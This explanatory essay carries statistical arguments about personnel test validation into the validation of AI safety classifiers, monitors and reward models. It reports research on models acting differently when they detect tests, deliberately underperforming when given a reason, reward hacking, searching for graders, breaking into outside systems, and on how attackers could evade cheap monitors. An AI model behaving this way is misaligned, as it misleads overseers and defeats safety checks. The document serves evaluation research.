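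Warning people about faking helps a little. Kluger and Colella (1993) warned 214 of 249 applicants for nurse's assistant jobs. The warning reduced exaggeration on questions with an obviously desirable answer but made no difference on the others.

### Can employees stand in for applicants?

These doubts about motivation were part of a wider dispute over concurrent studies. Barrett, Phillips and Alexander (1981) reviewed the standard objections, which include range restriction, differences in motivation and background, and the effect of job experience on employees' test scores. They concluded from the available data that these differences had little effect on validity coefficients. In one comparison, Bemis (1968) had found almost identical coefficients in concurrent and predictive studies of the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery.

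Smith lists Guion and Cranny (1982) on the other side, among the psychologists who considered predictive studies clearly superior and thought that employees might not try as hard as applicants. Both sides recognised that evidence from ability tests might not apply to questionnaires, where motivation can have a greater effect.

The averages for concurrent and predictive studies that Sackett and colleagues used in the argument about range restriction come from *Metaanalyses of Validity Studies Published Between 1964 and 1982* (Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues, 1984). They are weak evidence about motivation. They combine 366 correlations for methods as different as personality tests, work samples and tests of physical strength, not just ability tests, and the mix of methods may differ between designs. Schmitt and colleagues also weighted each correlation by its sample size, so the average of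 .30 for predictive studies without selection is largely the result of one sample of 68,616 people, about three-quarters of the 90,552 in those studies.

Even a fair comparison of average validities could miss an effect of motivation. Uneven effort may raise validity in some concurrent studies and lower it in others, leaving the average unchanged. Range restriction might also lower validity coefficients for employees by about as much as exaggeration lowers them for applicants.

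*Personality Test Validation Research* (2003) compared validity among employees and applicants for each of seven traits, including conscientiousness, optimism and ambition. The differences were generally small, and which group had the higher validity varied by trait. The study also used simulations to estimate the error from validating a personality test on a company's employees, and the results supported the practice with a few caveats. These findings are reassuring for a company that combines several traits into one prediction, but less so for one that relies on a single trait.

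The most direct recent comparison is *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (Fine, 2025). It uses the terms of a hiring study, but its participants were consumers. It compares "incumbents", presumably existing customers, with applicants, whose scores had no range restriction, at two large financial institutions. The published sample sizes, 2,942 and 2,880, appear to be the totals for the two institutions, each including both groups. Everyone took the same assessment, and Fine checked it against the same criterion in both groups.

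Applicants showed signs of impression management, but validity did not differ significantly between applicants and incumbents. Fine therefore warns against correcting for range restriction. If the uncorrected coefficient for incumbents matches the one for applicants, correcting it upward will probably make it too high.

A finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a moderate one. If each institution's sample was split evenly between incumbents and applicants, the margin of error for the difference between their correlations would be about ±.07, and a less even split would make it wider. Schmitt and colleagues found an average validity of .15 for personality measures, so a difference of .07 would be almost half the validity of a typical personality measure.

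Validity may also have been equally low in both groups for different reasons, range restriction among the incumbents and exaggeration among the applicants. A correction for range restriction would then give a good estimate of how well honest answers predict the criterion, but it would overestimate how well the assessment works on applicants, who don't all answer honestly. Fine's warning holds under either explanation for an institution that has to decide about applicants.

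Both of Fine's comparisons used the same personality questionnaire. How much people exaggerate depends on how easily they can guess the desirable answer, so another questionnaire could give a different result at the same institutions. The result for an ability test could differ more, because applicants can't exaggerate their ability and the main concern is whether incumbents make an effort. People who want a financial product may also have less reason to exaggerate than people who want a job. To isolate the effect of motivation, a researcher would have to tell a random half of one group that the result will count, much as Jennings did with the supervisors, but with enough people to compare the correlations in the two halves.

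## Incentives behind the data used to validate AI safeguards

People write the prompts in a safety classifier's validation data and often label them, and other models write the responses. The classifier itself can't try harder when a test counts, but the incentives of these people and models can skew its measured performance. A company has to consider those incentives to judge whether the figures are likely to be too high or too low.

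| Whose behaviour | What they gain during validation | How use differs | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and testers who write prompts | Amusement, a wage or a prize | Someone who wants a harmful answer keeps trying | Recall looks too high |
| Raters who label prompts | The same pay for careful and careless labels | A wrong verdict affects a real user | Correlation and recall look too low |
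| Models under test | Nothing directly, but training may have rewarded behaviour that scores well | Fewer signs of a test | The model usually looks too safe |
| A model in training against a reward model | High-scoring behaviour becomes more common | A fixed test set contains answers that nobody optimised against this reward model | The reward model looks too reliable |

### Users and testers who give up early

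A curious user who gets a refusal usually has little reason to try again. A tester on an hourly wage earns the same whether or not the classifier catches the prompt. A bounty hunter earns money only by succeeding, but will stop when the prize no longer seems worth the time. Someone who wants the harmful answer itself may value it more than any prize. Test prompts are therefore probably easier to catch than a determined person's prompts, so measured recall is probably too high. Screening usually makes measured recall too low instead, because the existing filter removes the easy prompts.

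Recall is also measured per prompt, but a determined person needs only one success. If a classifier catches 90% of harmful prompts and attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent. A classifier that catches one prompt will probably catch a close variant, which lowers the chance, but people also learn from refusals, which raises it.

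WildChat provides some evidence of how well volunteers represent ordinary users. Its volunteers, who wanted free access to ChatGPT, rarely persisted with a request. Sheahan and Carroll report that about 67% of the conversations in their sample had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat conversations to predict which of two models would misbehave more in production, they were right 63.9% of the time. Their estimates of how often each failure would occur were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent production chats. WildChat's age may explain part of that difference. The failures were mostly ordinary ones, such as an assistant misreporting its work, so volunteers' chats may be a worse guide to deliberate attacks.

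Recent traffic from ordinary users can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of one million would have about a 10% chance of including one.

To measure the effect of a bounty, a company could randomly assign testers to an hourly wage or a bounty and give both groups the same time with the same classifier. It should compare both the share of testers who succeed and the classifier's recall on their prompts, since the bounty group may just write more prompts.

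Incentives also help only if testers attack the system being validated. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, describes low-compute monitors that Anthropic built to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The monitors reuse computations that the language model performs anyway. One of them, made by retraining only the model's last layer, did about as well as a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size. Of the roughly 6,500 harmful prompts in the test set, around 4,000 were automatically altered versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions, and 2,500 came from testers who had attacked a different set of safeguards.

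Each of those 2,500 prompts had drawn a harmful response from the earlier system, but the testers had no knowledge of the new monitors and no access to them. Catching these prompts is therefore evidence that a monitor doesn't share the earlier system's weaknesses, but it is little evidence about the monitor's own weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the low-compute monitors might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is probing. Direct attacks could therefore change which monitor performs best, as well as lowering every monitor's score.

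The same problem affects their two-stage design, in which a monitor that uses little compute dismisses prompts that look safe and passes the rest to a classifier that uses much more. On the fixed test set, the best versions cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. But an attacker would only need to find prompts that the monitor dismisses, because the classifier never scores those. Cunningham and colleagues say that people must attack these monitors directly before anyone deploys them.

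### Careless labels

A rater who gets the same pay for a careful label as for a careless one has little reason to read a long conversation twice. Random lapses add noise to the criterion. If they are unrelated to the score under test, they lower the validity coefficient by a predictable amount:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the criterion)

Reliability is the share of variance that is not random error. If two raters are equally careful and make errors independently, it equals the correlation between their labels. Hunter corrected a correlation of .28 for error in supervisors' ratings and got .36, which implies that the ratings had a reliability of about .60, since .36 × √.60 ≈ .28.

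When harm is rare, raters can agree on nearly every prompt and still produce unreliable labels. In the earlier example with 100,000 prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, the new classifier's phi (the correlation between verdict and label) is .65 against the true labels. Raters who mislabel a random 1% of prompts would agree with each other 98% of the time, but they would mark 1,980 prompts as harmful, 990 of them wrongly. The reliability of their labels is .49, so the observed phi is .65 × √.49 = .46. Measured precision hardly changes, but measured recall falls by half because the classifier correctly does not flag nearly all of the 990 wrongly marked prompts.

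Screening makes this worse. Among the prompts that pass the filter in that example, only about one in 1,000 is harmful, and the reliability of the same raters' labels drops to .09. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the phi of .27 on those prompts falls to .08 when calculated with these labels.

The formula doesn't hold if the raters' errors are related to the classifier's score. For example, a rater who sees the classifier's verdict and accepts it to save time will make the same mistakes as the classifier, which raises the correlation. Adding raters does not solve this. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) analyse panels of AI judges whose errors are correlated. If the average correlation is ρ, a panel of J judges is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. With ρ at .50, five judges are equivalent to 1.7, and no panel is equivalent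 to more than two. The arithmetic is the same for human raters. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all of them share, so a company needs an outside check on quality.

Models do much of the labelling in recent safety research. They don't get bored, but their labels can still be unreliable. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with their own blind labels on whether a model had said that it was being tested. The two sets of labels agreed on 90% of 40 responses, with a kappa of .80 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

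Agreement on the finer question of what kind of test the model suspected was 91.7% for its ordinary responses, but 72.7% after the researchers altered its internal activity to make it more suspicious of tests. An average across conditions would have hidden this difference. If label quality differs between two conditions, the labels may account for part of the difference in results.

A model used as a judge may give inconsistent ratings when the scale and instructions change. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate how far models' responses showed that they recognised a test, once from 0 to 3 and once from 0 to 100. For the fully or partly trained versions of the Olmo 3 models, about 3% to 6% of responses scored above zero on the short scale and 57% to 67% on the long one. Agreement between the two was barely above chance (kappa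 of .03 to .06). The judge was instructed to choose the lower category when in doubt on the short scale, so the two ratings may have measured different things. Repeating the ratings on either scale alone would not have revealed this disagreement.

### Models that recognise a test

Many safeguards score a model's responses, so their validation data depend on how that model behaves during the test. If a model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and refuses more often than it does in use, the test overstates its safety. The test also yields few harmful responses, so the data used to validate a classifier cover a narrower range of harmfulness.

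Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation was a test or real use. Other copies searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it. The simulated conversations in the table are real conversations for which GPT-5.2 wrote a new final reply.

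| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column of percentages shows whether the model can recognise a test when asked, but it may not have noticed the test while working. The model relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out its abilities or seeking help with schoolwork.

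Rates of evaluation awareness vary widely between models and tests. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* says that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate Apollo had observed by May 2026. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports results from Neo Research, which used fictional scenarios that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on awareness, GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. In contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, in its tasks, frontier models very rarely mentioned being tested.

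Smaller open models are much worse at recognising tests. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 of them to distinguish test conversations from real ones. The best had an AUC of .714, compared with .819 for people. Some of the better models mainly recognised the format. When the researchers mixed formats and purposes so that format no longer indicated which conversations were tests, the AUC of one Gemma model fell from .676 to .508, about the same as guessing.

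### Does awareness change behaviour?

Zhuang and Aranguri took 55 harmful prompts that tended to make the open model Qwen3-32B suspicious and had it answer each one 500 times. They then sorted the answers by what the model wrote about being tested in its reasoning.

| What the reasoning said | Answers | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a test | 17,889 | 35% |
| The user is testing its abilities | 2,863 | 43% |
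| The user is testing its limits | 3,008 | 80% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54% |
| A test of no particular kind | 1,103 | 77% |

The model refused 45% of the time overall and 35% of the time when it didn't mention a test. If awareness of being tested caused the whole difference, it raised the overall refusal rate by ten percentage points. But prompts that make a model suspect a test may be ones it would refuse anyway.

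To test for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri took answers whose reasoning did not mention a test, replaced one sentence of that reasoning and let the model continue, using 52 prompts with 50 continuations each. The refusal rate was 21.9 percentage points higher when the new sentence said the user was testing the model's ability to refuse than when it said the user was testing its ability to follow complex instructions. (One passage of the paper reverses the signs, but its discussion supports this direction.) The effect therefore depends on what the model thinks is being tested, which cannot be seen from a single rate of test awareness.

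*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. Nayan and colleagues found some evidence of this in a mid-sized model, Qwen2-7B, whose compliance with harmful requests rose by 30 percentage points when the prompt described the situation as hypothetical.

Across 35 models, average compliance was 18.0% with the original prompts, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Saying that the situation was real lowered compliance at least as much as mentioning a grader, so the models did not behave well only when they expected a grade.

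Other experiments change the model's internal activity. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a test in which Anthropic suppressed features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Heidari and colleagues call the evidence from further studies mixed. One study found that stated awareness of being tested had little causal effect on the test results of open reasoning models, while another found that it raised refusal rates in Kimi K2.5.

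Excluding responses that mention a test may not remove the effect of test awareness. Heidari and colleagues found that six open models' statements correlated only weakly (always below .19) with an internal signal that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a certain coding style more often in test-like settings. After they removed every detectable mention of a test from one model's reasoning, its use of that style still differed by 7 percentage points between settings. The difference was 65 points in a smaller model.

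Anthropic said it did not publish full results from three families of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model's outputs often stated that it was being tested, and Anthropic assumed that it also detected tests when its outputs did not mention them (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of another frontier model for a similar reason.

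As with effort among employees, a shift that is the same for every model would leave their ranking unchanged. The large differences in awareness between models make a uniform shift unlikely, but one comparison still found similar rankings. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models by how often they misbehaved in WildChat conversations and compared the ranking with results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. For the 11 models in both sets, the two methods put 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. However, the models came from several developers and differed in age, and such a wide range makes agreement more likely. The two methods might agree less on models that a company would seriously consider for the same job.

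Realistic tests reduce the problem by giving models fewer signs that they are being tested. In the GPT-5.2 data, simulated use produced about as much test awareness as real use. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, which need working files and websites. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools and asked another model to tell simulated runs from real ones. With only basic simulation, the second model mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. When the simulator had the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

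### Is this motivation?

A job applicant wants the job and has to live with the result. Language models are not known to have a comparable stake, but their behaviour can still depend on incentives. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a question-answering test in which the model learned that a high score would block its deployment. The model reasoned increasingly about the evaluation as training progressed. This increase did not appear in a second version of the test, where a low score would block deployment. Longer reasoning cannot easily explain the general rise in metagaming, which also occurred in a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

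*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that such reasoning can affect results. When the researchers gave models a reason to do badly on a test, the models did badly. In 2,402 of 2,419 cases, the model's reasoning discussed underperforming, and replacing that reasoning with ordinary reasoning restored the correct answer. The models behaved like an employee who fails a test on purpose, except that the researchers supplied the reason.

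Motivation may be the wrong word, because simpler explanations fit many of the other results. Nayan's models often reacted to format, and Montoya's had learned a coding habit that gained them nothing. In one of OpenAI's tests, reasoning about oversight increased during training, but the rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started. OpenAI also found the reasoning hard to interpret, because the model used words such as "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably and was sometimes wrong about what the test rewarded.

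The evidence supports the claim that some models respond to incentives, but it doesn't show that they want anything. The weaker claim is enough for validation, because an evaluator can vary what a model is told about the stakes, as a psychologist can with people, without settling what, if anything, the model wants.

### A model trained to score well

A model in training against a reward model more closely resembles an applicant, because a high score changes what happens to it. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. The reward model's largest overestimates are concentrated at the top of the score range, much as the students who faked their answers took most of the top scores.

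When errors are well-behaved, picking the highest-scoring of many answers inflates the score without making the choice worse. Suppose that quality and error both follow bell curves, the score is their sum, and score and quality correlate at .60. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, on average 36% of that answer's lead over the mean score comes from quality and 64% from error. These shares stay the same with 1,000 answers, so expected quality rises from 1.06 to 1.94 standard deviations above average. Afrin and Shihab prove a more general limit on how far the selected answer's score can exceed its quality. The part of the limit that comes from searching grows slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers.

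That limit assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. If each new answer depends on earlier scores, it also assumes that the errors stay as small as before, given all the earlier answers and scores. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers cannot establish this, because nobody chose those answers in response to the reward model's scores.

A reward model's error can be too rare for a benchmark to detect reliably but still have a large effect after training. Suppose one answer in 100,000 has a feature that the reward model vastly overrates, and all other answers score the same. A benchmark with 7,500 answers has a 7% chance of including any such answer, and misjudging one would hardly affect the average. At the point where the reward balances the penalty for drifting from the starting model, training has multiplied the odds of an overrated answer by e^(d/b), where d is its advantage in score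 and b is the weight of the penalty. Overrated answers then make up 3% of the trained model's output if d is 8 times b, and 62% if d is 12 times b.

Training may never reach an overrated answer, because the model has to write an answer before training can reward it. This fits Shang and colleagues' finding that errors on answers a model almost never writes usually have little effect. But a long training run can produce millions of answers, and once the overrated answer has been written and rewarded a few times, it stops being rare. The danger therefore depends on how long and how hard a developer trains, which a benchmark score does not reflect.

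Lai and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since RRM-32B's reward kept rising as the assistant got worse. OpenAI saw related changes while training o3, whose reasoning increasingly discussed what the task rewarded. In some cases, the model searched its working environment for a grader it assumed was there. In its assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems, Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. It also says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage misbehaviour.

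Averaging several reward models helps only against errors they don't share. If all of them overrate the same kind of answer, the average does too, and training pushes the model towards such answers. A developer can check for this by sampling answers at several points during training and having people judge them, or by using an exact test such as running the code. If the reward rises but the independent judgements don't improve, the model has learned to produce answers that the reward models overrate.

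### Could screening and weak incentives cancel out?

Screening usually makes recall look too low and half-hearted testers make it look too high, but a company can't rely on the two errors to roughly cancel, as an invented example shows. Casual users write 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and determined users write the other 100. The existing filter catches 95% of the casual users' prompts and 45% of the determined users' prompts, leaving 45 and 55 respectively. Within each group, the new classifiers' errors are independent of the filter's.

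| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on casual prompts | 95% | 92% |
| Recall on determined prompts | 45% | 72% |
| Recall on all 1,000 harmful prompts | 90% | 90% |
| Recall on the 100 that passed the filter | 68% | 81% |

The screened figure of 68% underestimates how Classifier A will do on the company's current traffic without the old filter, which is 90%, and overestimates how well it stops determined people, which is 45%. These errors cancel only if determined people write 55% of the harmful prompts that the company wants to predict for. The company has no reason to expect that share, and the actual share could change as the product becomes more useful to determined people.

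The company also cannot apply the same adjustment to both classifiers, because the screened figure overstates recall on determined prompts by 23 percentage points for A but only 9 for B. In this example, the screened sample ranks the two correctly, while the full traffic makes them look equal. If B shared more of the filter's blind spots than A, the screened ranking could be wrong too.

Even if the errors in recall canceled, the precision estimate could still be wrong. Screening makes harmful prompts rarer and may remove harmless ones that the new classifier would also have flagged. Neither change depends on how hard the testers tried. The company therefore has to measure the two groups separately, by randomly auditing both blocked and allowed traffic and by rewarding people who know about the new classifier when they get past it.
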